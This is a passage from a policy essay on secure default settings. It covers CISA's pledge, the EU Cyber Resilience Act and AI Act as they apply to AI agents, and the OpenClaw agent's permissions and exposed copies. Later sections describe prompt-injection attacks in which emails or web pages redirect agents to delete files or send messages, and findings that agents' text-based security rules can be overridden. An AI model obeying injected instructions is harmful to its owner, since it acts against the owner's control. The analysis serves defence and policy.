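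The reports vary a lot in how informative they are. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* collected results from five companies six months into the pledge. AWS said nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time since April 2024, but it didn't give a total for comparison, and the count starts before the pledge did. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, was more informative. It said that 91% of its administrative users had MFA and that it wanted 100% of one main group of administrators to sign in with it.

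Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) mentions a Microsoft report that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on priority security work for 11 months. This figure measures effort and provides little evidence about customers' safety. Sophos told The Record in 2024 that it had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals, then said in July 2025 that it had not fully realised every goal. The goals are loose enough that both statements could be true.

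The goal on default passwords is among the hardest to check from outside. Cable said CISA had no single source of data on them and relied on what companies published. Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other security products, had already removed its default passwords before signing. Okta said it had completed the goal. Neither case shows how many default passwords companies removed because of the pledge, and there seems to be no estimate for signatories as a whole.

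Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode credited recent talk of secure design with speeding up improvements in software. The figures he gave in CSO's *Secure by Design is likely dead at CISA* (2025) show the share of web applications free of ten common types of flaw rising from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020. That rise came before CISA started its Secure by Design campaign in 2023, so it can't show whether the campaign had an effect.

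### Why three companies changed their defaults

Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud, made the most striking change by deciding to end password-only logins. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the change was due to start a year after a wave of attacks on more than 100 Snowflake customers' environments. The attackers had used stolen passwords, so the attacks explain the change much better than the pledge does, although CISA also includes Snowflake's announcement among its progress reports.

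Snowflake originally planned three stages. In April 2025, MFA would become the default for people in accounts that had not set their own login policy. In August it would become compulsory for everyone signing in with a password, and in November password-only logins would end altogether. In May, Snowflake (2025) exempted logins through outside tools such as Power BI until March 2026. *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, Snowflake's planning guide for customers, gives a final date of October 2026, 11 months later than first planned.

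According to the guide, the last two months of that delay came after customers said the timetable was too complex. In February 2026 Snowflake added a tool, described in its *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026), that shows customers which users still need to switch and lets them extend their deadlines. *Action Required*, a notice from Keboola, whose service runs on Snowflake, gives 7 September 2026 as the start of the final block on passwords for automated accounts. Snowflake would not tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA before the change, so the effect of the change is hard to measure.

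Microsoft began requiring MFA for its Azure, Entra and Intune cloud services in mid-October 2024, five months after the pledge began. The Record describes this as in line with the pledge. But Microsoft was already under heavy pressure over its security failures and had started its own improvement programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Microsoft would probably have made this change anyway, though the pledge may have affected the timing.

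The pledge is more likely to have caused a change at Fortinet. After signing, the company turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices, a step the pledge suggests. The Record's account mentions no breach or customer demand behind the decision. Fortinet's security chief said the change had "measurably increased" how many customers installed updates, but gave no figure.

Okta gave the clearest statement that the pledge itself made a difference. Its security chief said that while making the commitment, the company found exceptions to some of its defaults and intended to close them. This effect is modest but believable, because a company with good intentions may never check all its old settings until someone has to sign a document about them.

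### The programme since 2025

Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration. The programme's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving too. A month earlier, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles.

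Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told CSO that the office had relied largely on "sermons" rather than rewards or punishments, and that he expected them to stop. They haven't stopped entirely, as CISA was still urging software makers to fix recurring weaknesses at the source in September 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*).

The list of signatories has also kept growing since the people who ran the programme left, from just over 250 when Lord and Zabierek departed to 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense. This may show real interest in the goals, but it also suggests that signing requires little of companies. Cable had planned to bring in an outside organisation to assess progress and to add tougher requirements in the second year. No such assessment seems to have appeared, and the pledge still had its original seven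 goals in January 2026.

Lord and Zabierek have since started a successor outside government. On 9 November, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) announced a nonprofit that will try to measure the state of software security and change the incentives behind it. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as an attempt to take their work on the pledge further. The institute could provide the independent measurement the pledge lacked. So far it has released a podcast episode and a response to a government consultation, and it is asking for donations.

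### The end of compulsory attestations

As a major buyer of software, the federal government had more leverage over suppliers than the pledge gave it. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* describes a policy that began in September 2022 and led to a standard attestation form in March 2024. Like the UK's statement of compliance, the form was a self-declaration, in which a supplier stated that it followed certain secure development practices.

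President Biden later ordered a tougher version that would have required suppliers to submit validated attestations with supporting evidence. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025 (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors*, 2025). The basic form lasted until 23 January 2026, when the White House budget office ended agencies' duty to collect it. The office's director, Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and told each agency to set requirements that fit its own risks.

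It is fair to call the form "unproven", since nobody seems to have shown that it made software safer. The complaint that it was burdensome is more doubtful. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that the industry group SAFECode "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome" and mainly objected that it covered too few practices. But Lipner runs SAFECode and was thinking of companies with mature security programmes, so smaller suppliers might well disagree.

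Agencies can still ask for the form or write security terms into their contracts. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) warns that suppliers may now face different requirements from each agency, or even each contract. That could be more work for them than one form. The form would not have fixed insecure defaults by itself, because it covered how a company develops software, not which settings it ships.

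### What a pledge can do that a law cannot

A pledge can start quickly. CISA launched this one 13 months after it began its campaign, whereas the UK took about six years to go from a voluntary code to a password law in force. AWS began requiring MFA for administrator accounts within two months of the launch. But some of that speed came from who signed. When AWS joined, its security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with the pledge.

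The pledge can also cover cloud software, which the British and Californian password rules leave out. A new default can have a much larger effect there because vendors that run their own services, such as Snowflake and Microsoft, can require MFA from existing customers as well as new ones. A legislature could write a law for cloud software, but CISA was able to act without one.

At a congressional hearing in December 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), subcommittee chairman Andrew Garbarino argued that the initiative had worked because it was voluntary. He warned that companies might stop cooperating if forced to adopt requirements they could not meet. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, pointed out that the programme had no enforcement mechanism.

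Garbarino has a point about cooperation. Companies sent engineers to CISA's monthly meetings to discuss what had gone well and badly, and they might have sent lawyers if CISA could fine them. But his argument applies only to companies that want to cooperate. A company that ships a shared password to save money can decline to sign. It can also sign and publish nothing, and Cable said that CISA would not remove such companies from the list. The FTC could still sue a company that falsely claimed to have removed its default passwords, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to make a good-faith effort.

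In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, compared the campaign to the one for safer cars in the 1960s, when Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped turn the public against dangerous designs. The comparison is a good one, but it is an argument for regulation. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, the year after the book came out, and federal rules soon required seat belts in new cars.

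### Whether a pledge covers agents

There seems to be no comparable public pledge on what an AI agent may do when a customer first installs it. Some companies that sell agents, including Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub, appear in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, and the pledge is broad enough to cover agents sold as business software. But none of its seven goals concerns permissions. MFA makes it harder for a stranger to log in to an agent's control panel, and good logs help a customer work out what an agent did, but neither limits what the agent can do after reading a malicious email.

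CISA could add a goal on permissions without new legislation, but "measurable progress" would be a poor way to word it. Suppose a vendor ships an agent with ten permissions turned on, including one to delete files. The vendor could turn off calendar access, leave deletion on, and report a 10% improvement. A better goal would commit each company to publishing, by a fixed date, a list of what a new installation of each agent it sells can do without asking the user. Anyone could then install a copy and check the list.

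## Europe's duty to ship a secure default configuration

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, will require companies that sell connected hardware or software in the European Union to ship it with secure default settings from 11 December 2027. Unlike the British and Californian laws, it covers downloaded software, so it applies to an AI agent that someone installs on a laptop. It does not apply to an agent that people use only through a browser. The regulation mostly leaves manufacturers to work out which settings are secure.

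### What the Act requires

Among other security requirements, the Act's first annex obliges manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and give users a way to reset them to their original state. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that whether a default is secure depends on the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and the manufacturer's own assessment of the risks. In one of their examples, the maker of a microcontroller (a small chip that runs a device) with built-in networking might have to ship it with the network connections off. The company that builds the chip into a device can then turn on the ones it needs.

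That example comes close to default-deny, and an agent vendor could copy it by shipping an agent with email and file deletion turned off. But the Act doesn't clearly require this. The vendor of an agent for tidying folders could argue in its risk assessment that deleting files is part of the product's purpose, and leave deletion on. A manufacturer can even decide that the secure-default requirement doesn't apply to its product, if it justifies this in its technical documentation.

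Europe's duty to ship a secure default configuration is much harder to check than a password ban, because an inspector who challenges an agent's permissions under the Act may have to read the vendor's risk assessment and explain why it is wrong.

The reset requirement could be more useful for agents than for cameras. Over a year, a user might give an agent access to email, a calendar and a shopping account, and then forget having done so. A reset would restore the agent's original permissions in one step. This would help little if those permissions were too broad, and the requirement doesn't specify whether a reset must also cancel the agent's access to other companies' services.

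The Act's one express exception lets a manufacturer ship a less secure configuration if the product is tailor-made for a particular business customer and the two have explicitly agreed to it. Under the FAQs, software that a company develops for one customer's closed network could qualify, but a customer-management platform sold to many businesses does not, even if each buyer can adapt it with plugins. Most business agents resemble the platform, so a vendor that sells the same agent to 500 firms can't use the exception to ship it with every permission on, even if each firm connects its own tools.

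### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

Most manufacturers will assess their own products. They prepare the risk assessment and other documents, sign a declaration that the product complies, and add the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU product rules. They must keep the documents for at least ten years and give them to regulators on request. This resembles the UK's statement of compliance, except that the manufacturer must also record its reasoning.

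The Act sets stricter procedures for products it classes as important or critical. Browsers, password managers and operating systems are in the lower of the two important classes, and their makers can assess themselves only if they fully follow a recognised standard or certification scheme. Firewalls are in the higher one and need an outside assessment or a certificate.

No category covers AI agents in general. One category covers general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, so it might include an agent that mainly runs a household's devices. A product's category depends on its core function, so an agent that contains a browser does not count as a browser. The Commission can add categories without a new Act, normally with at least 12 months' notice, so it could require outside assessment of agents if self-assessment worked badly.

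National authorities can fine a company that breaks the security requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €250 million. The authorities set the fine in each case and must consider the company's size and any earlier fines for a similar breach. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records that the authorities have formed a joint group under the German cybersecurity agency, BSI. The authorities can't enforce the duty on defaults until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

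### When the duties start

The Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a full notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

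This duty may already matter for agents. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, "susceptibility" or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include an agent's susceptibility to prompt injection. A vendor that learns attackers are hijacking its installed agent this way probably has to report it.

The remaining duties, including the one on defaults, start on 11 December 2027. No amendment seems to have moved either date. An article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, describes the dates as unchanged (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). In December 2026, Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave December 2027 as the start of the full duties.

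Products already on the EU market when the duty on defaults takes effect are exempt from it unless somebody substantially modifies them. For hardware, each unit counts separately, so a camera made in 2028 must comply even if its design dates from 2025. For software, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, treats every copy of a version as having reached the market on the day the vendor first offered that version. On this reading, a vendor could release an agent with every permission on in November 2027, before the duty takes effect, and still offer the same version a year later.

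Few agents would avoid this duty for long, because vendors keep adding features. Under the Act's recitals, an update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not cover, or if it increases the security risk. An update that lets an agent send email, rather than only read it, would probably qualify. The vendor would then have to treat the updated agent as a new product and give it secure defaults.

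Companies may also release unfinished software that does not comply, if they label it clearly and offer it only for as long as they need to test it. They must still assess its risks and comply as far as possible. Vendors often call a new agent a "preview" or a "beta", so a regulator may have to decide whether a preview with a million users still counts as a test.

### Who decides what counts as secure

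The Act follows the usual EU approach to product safety, as *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Legislators set broad requirements, and European standards bodies write technical standards that companies can use to show they meet those requirements. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that products following it meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can choose not to follow the standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way.

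An earlier dispute over passwords shows how much power this gives the people who write the standard. Separate EU rules require many internet-connected radio devices, such as Wi-Fi cameras, to avoid harming networks and to protect users' personal data and money. The rules do not mention passwords. In August 2022 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, and they produced the three-part standard EN 18031.

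Ezurio's *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138* identifies the two disputed clauses, one on factory default passwords and one on all other passwords. A device could apparently satisfy both even if it let the owner go without a password. A manufacturer could then have claimed the presumption of conformity for a camera whose password screen had a "skip" button.

The European Commission (2025) cited EN 18031 in January 2025 but added a restriction to all three parts of the standard. The restriction withholds the presumption of conformity if "the user is allowed not to set and use any password". The Spanish government's *Guia aplicacion EN 18031* reproduces this wording.

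The restriction does not ban optional passwords. IB-Lenhardt's *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)* advises manufacturers of affected devices to consult a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. So the camera's manufacturer could still try to persuade an assessor that the "skip" button is safe, though most manufacturers would probably find it cheaper to remove the button.

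Making passwords optional is a poor rule for a camera or a router, since many owners would skip setting one and may never come back to it. It has some merit for a smart lamp, whose owner might want anyone in the house to use it and might find a password a nuisance.

The standards bodies wrote the password rule, and the Commission decided how much legal weight to give it. The European Parliament never voted on the disputed clauses. This worked fairly well because the Commission noticed the problem and a missing password is easy to recognise.

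A similar gap in a standard for agents could be harder to spot. Suppose a vendor could comply by shipping an agent with no permissions and asking the user to choose a permission level during setup. The vendor could put a large "allow everything" button on the setup screen. The default would be secure, but many users would give the agent full access within a minute.

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are running late. cyberresilienceact.eu reported on 27 July that the European Commission had not yet cited any of them, so no manufacturer could claim the presumption of conformity under the Act. In June, the standard on general principles and four for chips and smartcards were nearly complete, according to the Commission's minutes. Many others were about to go out for public comment. The standards body ETSI is writing 17 for particular products, including browsers, operating systems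 and routers.

The Commission was also preparing a second request, for standards on products outside the important and critical categories, which would include most agents. EN 18031 took nearly 30 months from the Commission's request to its citation. If the Commission asked for a standard on agents in early 2027 and it took as long, the standard would arrive in mid-2029, about 18 months after the duty on defaults begins. Until then, agent vendors would have to rely on more general standards and their own risk assessments.

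### Which agents the Act covers

The Act has no separate rule for AI agents, so whether it covers one depends on how people get the agent and where it runs. The table shows how the Act's text and the Commission's guidance on ordinary software apply to the main cases.

| Agent | Does the Act cover it? | Responsible manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent, installed on a laptop | Yes | The company that markets it under its own name |
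| Runs in the vendor's cloud, used only through a browser | No | None under the Act |
| Runs in the vendor's cloud, used through the vendor's phone app | Yes, including the cloud processing that the app needs | The vendor |
| Free and open source, with nobody making money from it | No | None under the Act |
| Open source, built into a paid product | Yes, as part of that product | The company that markets the product |

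The Cyber Resilience Act applies most clearly to agents that users install. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the Commission's final guidance from July 2026, which says the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, including browser extensions. The manufacturer is the company that develops the agent, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act applies to commercial vendors even if they offer the agent for free.

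An installed agent usually sends text to a language model on a remote server. If the vendor developed the model and the agent can't work without it, this remote processing counts as part of the product. If the agent uses another company's model, that service seems to fall outside the Act, because the vendor did not develop it and is not responsible for its design. The vendor still has to ship the agent itself with secure settings.

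Responsibility can also move to another company. If a reseller turns on every permission before selling the agent, that may count as a substantial modification and make the reseller the manufacturer of at least the part it changed. A supplier of software components is responsible only for the settings it ships, while the company that builds those components into its own agent is responsible for the finished product.

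Cloud agents are the largest gap in the Act's coverage. Under the final guidance, a remote program that people reach only through a browser is not a product, unless it supports the functions of one. If the vendor launches a phone app that depends on the same agent, the app is a product, and the Act also covers the cloud processing it needs. An agent with permission to send someone's email could therefore come under the Act because its vendor released an app, even if what the agent can do hasn't changed.

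A separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. It deals mainly with how a company manages its own security risks and has no equivalent rule on a product's default settings. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. But the exclusion of standalone cloud services closely follows the Act's recitals, so the court may see little reason to depart from it.

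Whether the Act covers an open-source agent depends on whether somebody supplies it commercially. A volunteer who puts an agent's code in a public repository is not placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's March draft. A free agent such as OpenClaw would therefore be outside the Act if nobody made money from it. As under the Product Liability Directive, charging for the agent or taking personal data in exchange can bring it under the Act. So could making a profit on paid support or using the agent to sell other services.

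A foundation or other organisation that supports an open-source project over a long period may count as a "steward" if the software is meant for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties, do not have to ship secure defaults, and cannot be fined under the Act. A company that builds the agent into a paid product takes on the full duties of a manufacturer and must check that the open-source code does not weaken the product's security.

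The reason for this exemption is sound, since volunteers might stop publishing useful software if they risked a large fine. But the exemption leaves nobody legally responsible for the defaults of a free agent that thousands of people install directly.

An EU country cannot impose extra cybersecurity requirements as a condition of sale for products that the Act covers. Germany, for example, could not require every installed agent sold there to start with no permissions if the Act did not require it. But it could set that condition for agents that its own public bodies buy.

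### What the AI Act adds for high-risk agents

The EU's AI Act contains a separate cybersecurity duty, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents, so the classification depends largely on what an agent does. Agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, while agents that write code or draft marketing emails usually aren't.

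Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack, including inputs that cause the model to make a mistake and tampering with training data. It does not mention prompt injection, default settings or permissions, although prompt injection plausibly belongs on the list of attacks.

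A high-risk agent under the AI Act can also be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the vendor's declaration demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, the law treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity duty. For these agents, a secure default configuration becomes part of complying with the AI Act. A recruitment agent that people use only through a browser can't take this route, so its vendor has to meet Article 15 directly.

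Nannini and colleagues argue that vendors of high-risk agents need to enforce limits on the agent's privileges outside the language model. A prompt injection might cause the email assistant from earlier to ignore an instruction never to send email, but the assistant could not send email if it had no tool for doing so.

Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing Article 15 for systems with tools must deal with privileges in the system's design. This is a strong engineering argument but a weaker legal one. A vendor could reply that Article 15 requires only measures appropriate to the risk, and that a well-trained model with good monitoring is enough. The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, could settle the question, but in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, and Nannini and colleagues present their account of what the standards will require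 as inference from the law. The Commission is also preparing guidance on how the two Acts fit together, which it tentatively planned to adopt by the end of 2026.

Limits outside the model would also make a rule on permissions easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether an agent has an email tool. If it does, no number of test messages can prove that the model will never misuse it. Nannini and colleagues advise vendors to start with a full list of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inspector could compare the listed actions with the tools in a new installation.

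## The defaults AI agents ship with

By default, strangers on the internet cannot reach a new installation of OpenClaw, a free personal AI agent, but the agent can run any command on the user's laptop without asking. When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, most of the alarm was about strangers getting access. Its maintainers have since made it harder to expose a copy by accident. They still let it run commands without asking, and they defend this as a deliberate choice.

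### What OpenClaw can reach

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot until 27 January 2026, when he renamed it Moltbot after a trademark complaint from the AI company Anthropic. Three days later it became OpenClaw. By then it had drawn two million visitors in a single week, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the new name.

People run OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented server and send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. A program called the gateway receives each message and passes it to the agent.

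OpenClaw's *Security* guide acknowledges that the agent can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read and write files, use network services, and message anyone on the services its owner has connected. Permission to run commands includes most of the others, since an agent with it can, for example, delete a folder without a separate deletion tool.

An intruder who took over the agent would get the same access. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the intruder could reach saved passwords for other services, browser profiles and password manager databases, and could send WhatsApp messages as the owner. OpenClaw also stores its login tokens for some other services in plain text, according to its *Docker networking, providers, and storage*. Anyone who copied the folder containing them could get into those accounts without controlling the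 agent.

### How many copies were exposed

An exposed instance is a running copy that people can reach from the public internet, whether or not it requires a login. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January by searching for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". That search would have missed copies under the newest name, which had first appeared online a day earlier.

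The security company SecurityScorecard also started with page titles and found 24,034. It then looked for the small icon that the control panel shows in a browser tab, and the count rose to 40,214. The total soon passed 135,000, Constantinescu (2026) reported on 12 February in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. A third company, Bitsight, scanned the whole internet daily for copies on OpenClaw's usual port, as Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.

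| Scan | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Page titles with the two older names | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of the usual port, added together | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Icon of the control panel | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | Reported by 12 February | Wider detection | Over 135,000 |

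The number of exposed copies was certainly growing, but this table does not show that it rose sixfold in two weeks. *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page in an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, attributes the last figure to "expanded detection". The count also depends on the unit, since the 40,214 instances were on only 28,663 internet addresses.

Most of the instances that Censys saw still required a token, a long password that the program generates, before anyone could use them. SecurityScorecard was more worried about known software flaws, and flagged 12,812 instances that an attacker could take over through them. That is 32% of 40,214, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives 63%, which looks hard to defend.

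The maintainers had fixed the three main flaws on 29 January, but 78% of the instances SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the older names. As with the open databases, many owners had not moved to the safer version. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot copies keep rising even after the project changed its name again.

### Whether the default or the user opened them

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default settings for exposing agents to the internet. According to Techzine's account of its report and Constantinescu's article, OpenClaw listens on every network address (0.0.0.0) unless the owner changes this. Censys, however, wrote that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the owner's machine. Underhill (2026) likewise wrote in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* that many operators had chosen to expose their copies for convenience.

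OpenClaw's default network setting depends on how people install it. The project's *Network exposure* gives local-only listening as the default on an ordinary computer. Inside a container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run), the default is 0.0.0.0, which means listening on every network interface. The setup script for Docker, the best-known container software, also chooses this wider setting, because otherwise the owner's browser could not reach the agent from outside the container.

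These were already the defaults in February. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an outside check of that month's code, found that the ordinary program listened locally and the Docker setup listened more widely. GitLab's entry on a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9 also describes the gateway as local by default. In OpenClaw's code history, *docs*, a change to the security notes, also names local listening as the default, while *fix*, a change to the Docker script, gives "lan".

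SecurityScorecard's claim was correct for Docker but not for an ordinary installation. Even with the wider setting, the February code would not start without a password or token. Earlier versions could run with no login if the owner chose that, and the February analysis concedes that they may have been more permissive in general.

Who was at fault, and what a rule on defaults could have done, depends on whether the exposed copies started out open or were opened by their owners. If every new copy had accepted connections from the whole internet without a login, the maintainers would have repeated MongoDB's mistake, and a rule requiring a safe default would have prevented most of the exposure. If owners opened copies that started out closed, the case is closer to Amazon's storage buckets, and the same rule would have changed little. Both happened, but none of the scans separated Docker copies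 from ordinary ones, so nobody can say how much of the total each explains.

The owners are also less to blame than they may seem. Cruz retraced the steps of someone who rents a server and wants to use the agent from anywhere, and at each step the program warned the owner and then let them carry on. During setup, this person chooses where OpenClaw should listen and picks the wide option. The browser then shows an error message with two safer, recommended ways to connect, along with the name of the setting that gets around the problem. After changing that setting, the owner still has to supply a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a".

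Other owners put a proxy, a program that forwards web traffic, in front of the agent on the same machine. The gateway trusted connections from its own computer, and the proxy made every visitor appear to come from there. Strangers could then get in without a login, even though the owner had not knowingly turned off any protection. *Known Vulnerabilities* reports that the security company JFrog found ways around the login on 93.4% of reachable copies. The guide doesn't say how many copies JFrog tested, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Censys's finding, but a login page was clearly weak evidence that a copy was safe.

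Accepting only local connections did not fully protect an agent either. One of the flaws fixed in January let an attacker steal the owner's token if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even on copies that no outsider could connect to, because the owner's browser could reach the agent.

### What the maintainers changed

Some of the fixes came before the scans. According to *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), OpenClaw's notes for a January release, anyone who found a bot on an app such as Telegram could previously use it, unless its owner had listed who was allowed to. From that version, a stranger who messages the bot gets a code, and the bot ignores them until the owner approves the code.

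In late January the maintainers removed the option to run the gateway without a login, and tightened the check that stops it listening for connections from other machines without a password or token. The option has apparently returned, since a later settings reference, OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, lists "none" as a login mode. But according to the current documentation, the gateway still won't start without a login if other machines can reach it.

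The gateway now also rejects traffic from a proxy on the same machine until the owner has identified the proxy in the settings. It refuses blank passwords and the sample ones printed in its documentation. Its security check only warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters, so one as short as "a" may still work.

According to OpenClaw's account of this work, which Steinberger wrote in the spring, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Steinberger complains that many amounted to pointing out that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do.

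The complaint about lazy reports is reasonable, but the number of invalid reports also depends on the defaults. The security guide lists prompt injection among the findings the project normally closes without action, unless the attack also gets past a rule, a login or a sandbox. Suppose an email tricks the agent into deleting a folder. If the agent had been set to ask before running commands, the deletion would have broken a rule. A new copy has no such rule, so the project would treat the deletion as expected behaviour.

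At least one default has become looser. An agent that receives an instruction in one app can now send messages through another, for example from a web chat to the chat service Discord, without the owner opting in. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that existing copies adopt this default when they upgrade, unless the owner had explicitly blocked it. Database vendors usually left old installations alone when they tightened a default, to avoid breaking them, but loosening a default breaks nothing, so vendors can apply it to every installation at once.

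Peter Steinberger of OpenClaw says that the project now belongs to a non-profit foundation with a full-time team and that companies use it in production. The foundation might therefore count as a steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in which case it would have no duty to ship secure defaults.

### What a new copy may do now

The project publishes a strict configuration that owners can paste in, which it calls a "hardened baseline in 60 seconds". The table compares it with a new installation.

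| Action | New installation | Strict configuration | How the owner removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write files | Yes, wherever its user account can | No | Turn the file tools back on |
| Run commands | Yes, without asking | No | Allow commands and turn off approval prompts |
| Send messages | Yes, through any connected service | Yes | None to remove |
| Obey messages from strangers | No, until the owner approves the sender | No, until the owner approves the sender | Set the policy to "open" and allow everyone |
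| Accept connections from other machines | No on an ordinary computer, yes in a container (with a login) | No | Choose the wider network setting |
| Run tools in a sandbox | No | No | None to remove |

OpenClaw's rules on who can reach the agent are now fairly close to default-deny, but its rules on what the agent can do are close to default-allow. One editing tool can change files only inside the agent's working folder, but this restricts very little because the agent can change files elsewhere with a shell command.

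OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the product as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator", and the security guide calls running commands without prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". This is defensible, because people install OpenClaw to do things on their computer, and it would be useless to them if it refused every command. Frequent prompts may not help much either, because users turn them off, according to the project's own roadmap.

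But the argument holds only if all the agent's instructions come from its owner. The security guide itself warns that any web page, email or attachment the agent reads can carry an attacker's instructions, even if only the owner can message it.

The argument is also weaker against a sandbox than against prompts. With OpenClaw's existing sandbox on, the agent can still run commands, but they run in a container that by default has no network connection, no administrator rights, and no access to the agent's usual working folder. These limits would get in the way of many tasks, such as sorting the owner's documents, so some owners would soon turn the sandbox off or share more folders with it. Those who shared folders would still be choosing which ones to risk, whereas a new copy of OpenClaw risks everything its account can reach.

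It is unclear whether OpenClaw has always run commands without prompts. The February code analysis lists human approval as the default for tools, which contradicts the current documentation. Either the maintainers relaxed the default after February or the analysis was wrong. The current behavior is easier to check, because OpenClaw includes a command that prints where the agent's commands will run and under which restrictions. An inspector could compare that output with what the agent does.

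### How far other agents share these defaults

OpenClaw isn't representative of every agent. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code out of their tests because those products have more tightly controlled environments, tools and permissions. They tested three similar agents alongside OpenClaw: IronClaw, which makes security a main aim; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment.

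Even the safer designs shared two weaknesses with OpenClaw. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same input to the model. They also enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages. In an ordinary operating system, a separate and more powerful layer enforces such rules, so taking over one program does not remove them. An agent's cautious defaults can therefore fail when somebody attacks it.

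Pirch and colleagues also found that agents of this type keep some of their security rules in text files that the model reads, and that later text can override those rules. An inspector who finds such a rule in a new installation should not count it as a protective default.

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate reviewer agent decides, in place of the user, whether to allow an action that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenClaw offers this feature to people who use OpenAI's models. Its roadmap describes the feature but gives no figures on how often the reviewer is right.

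### When a permission sets the size of the damage

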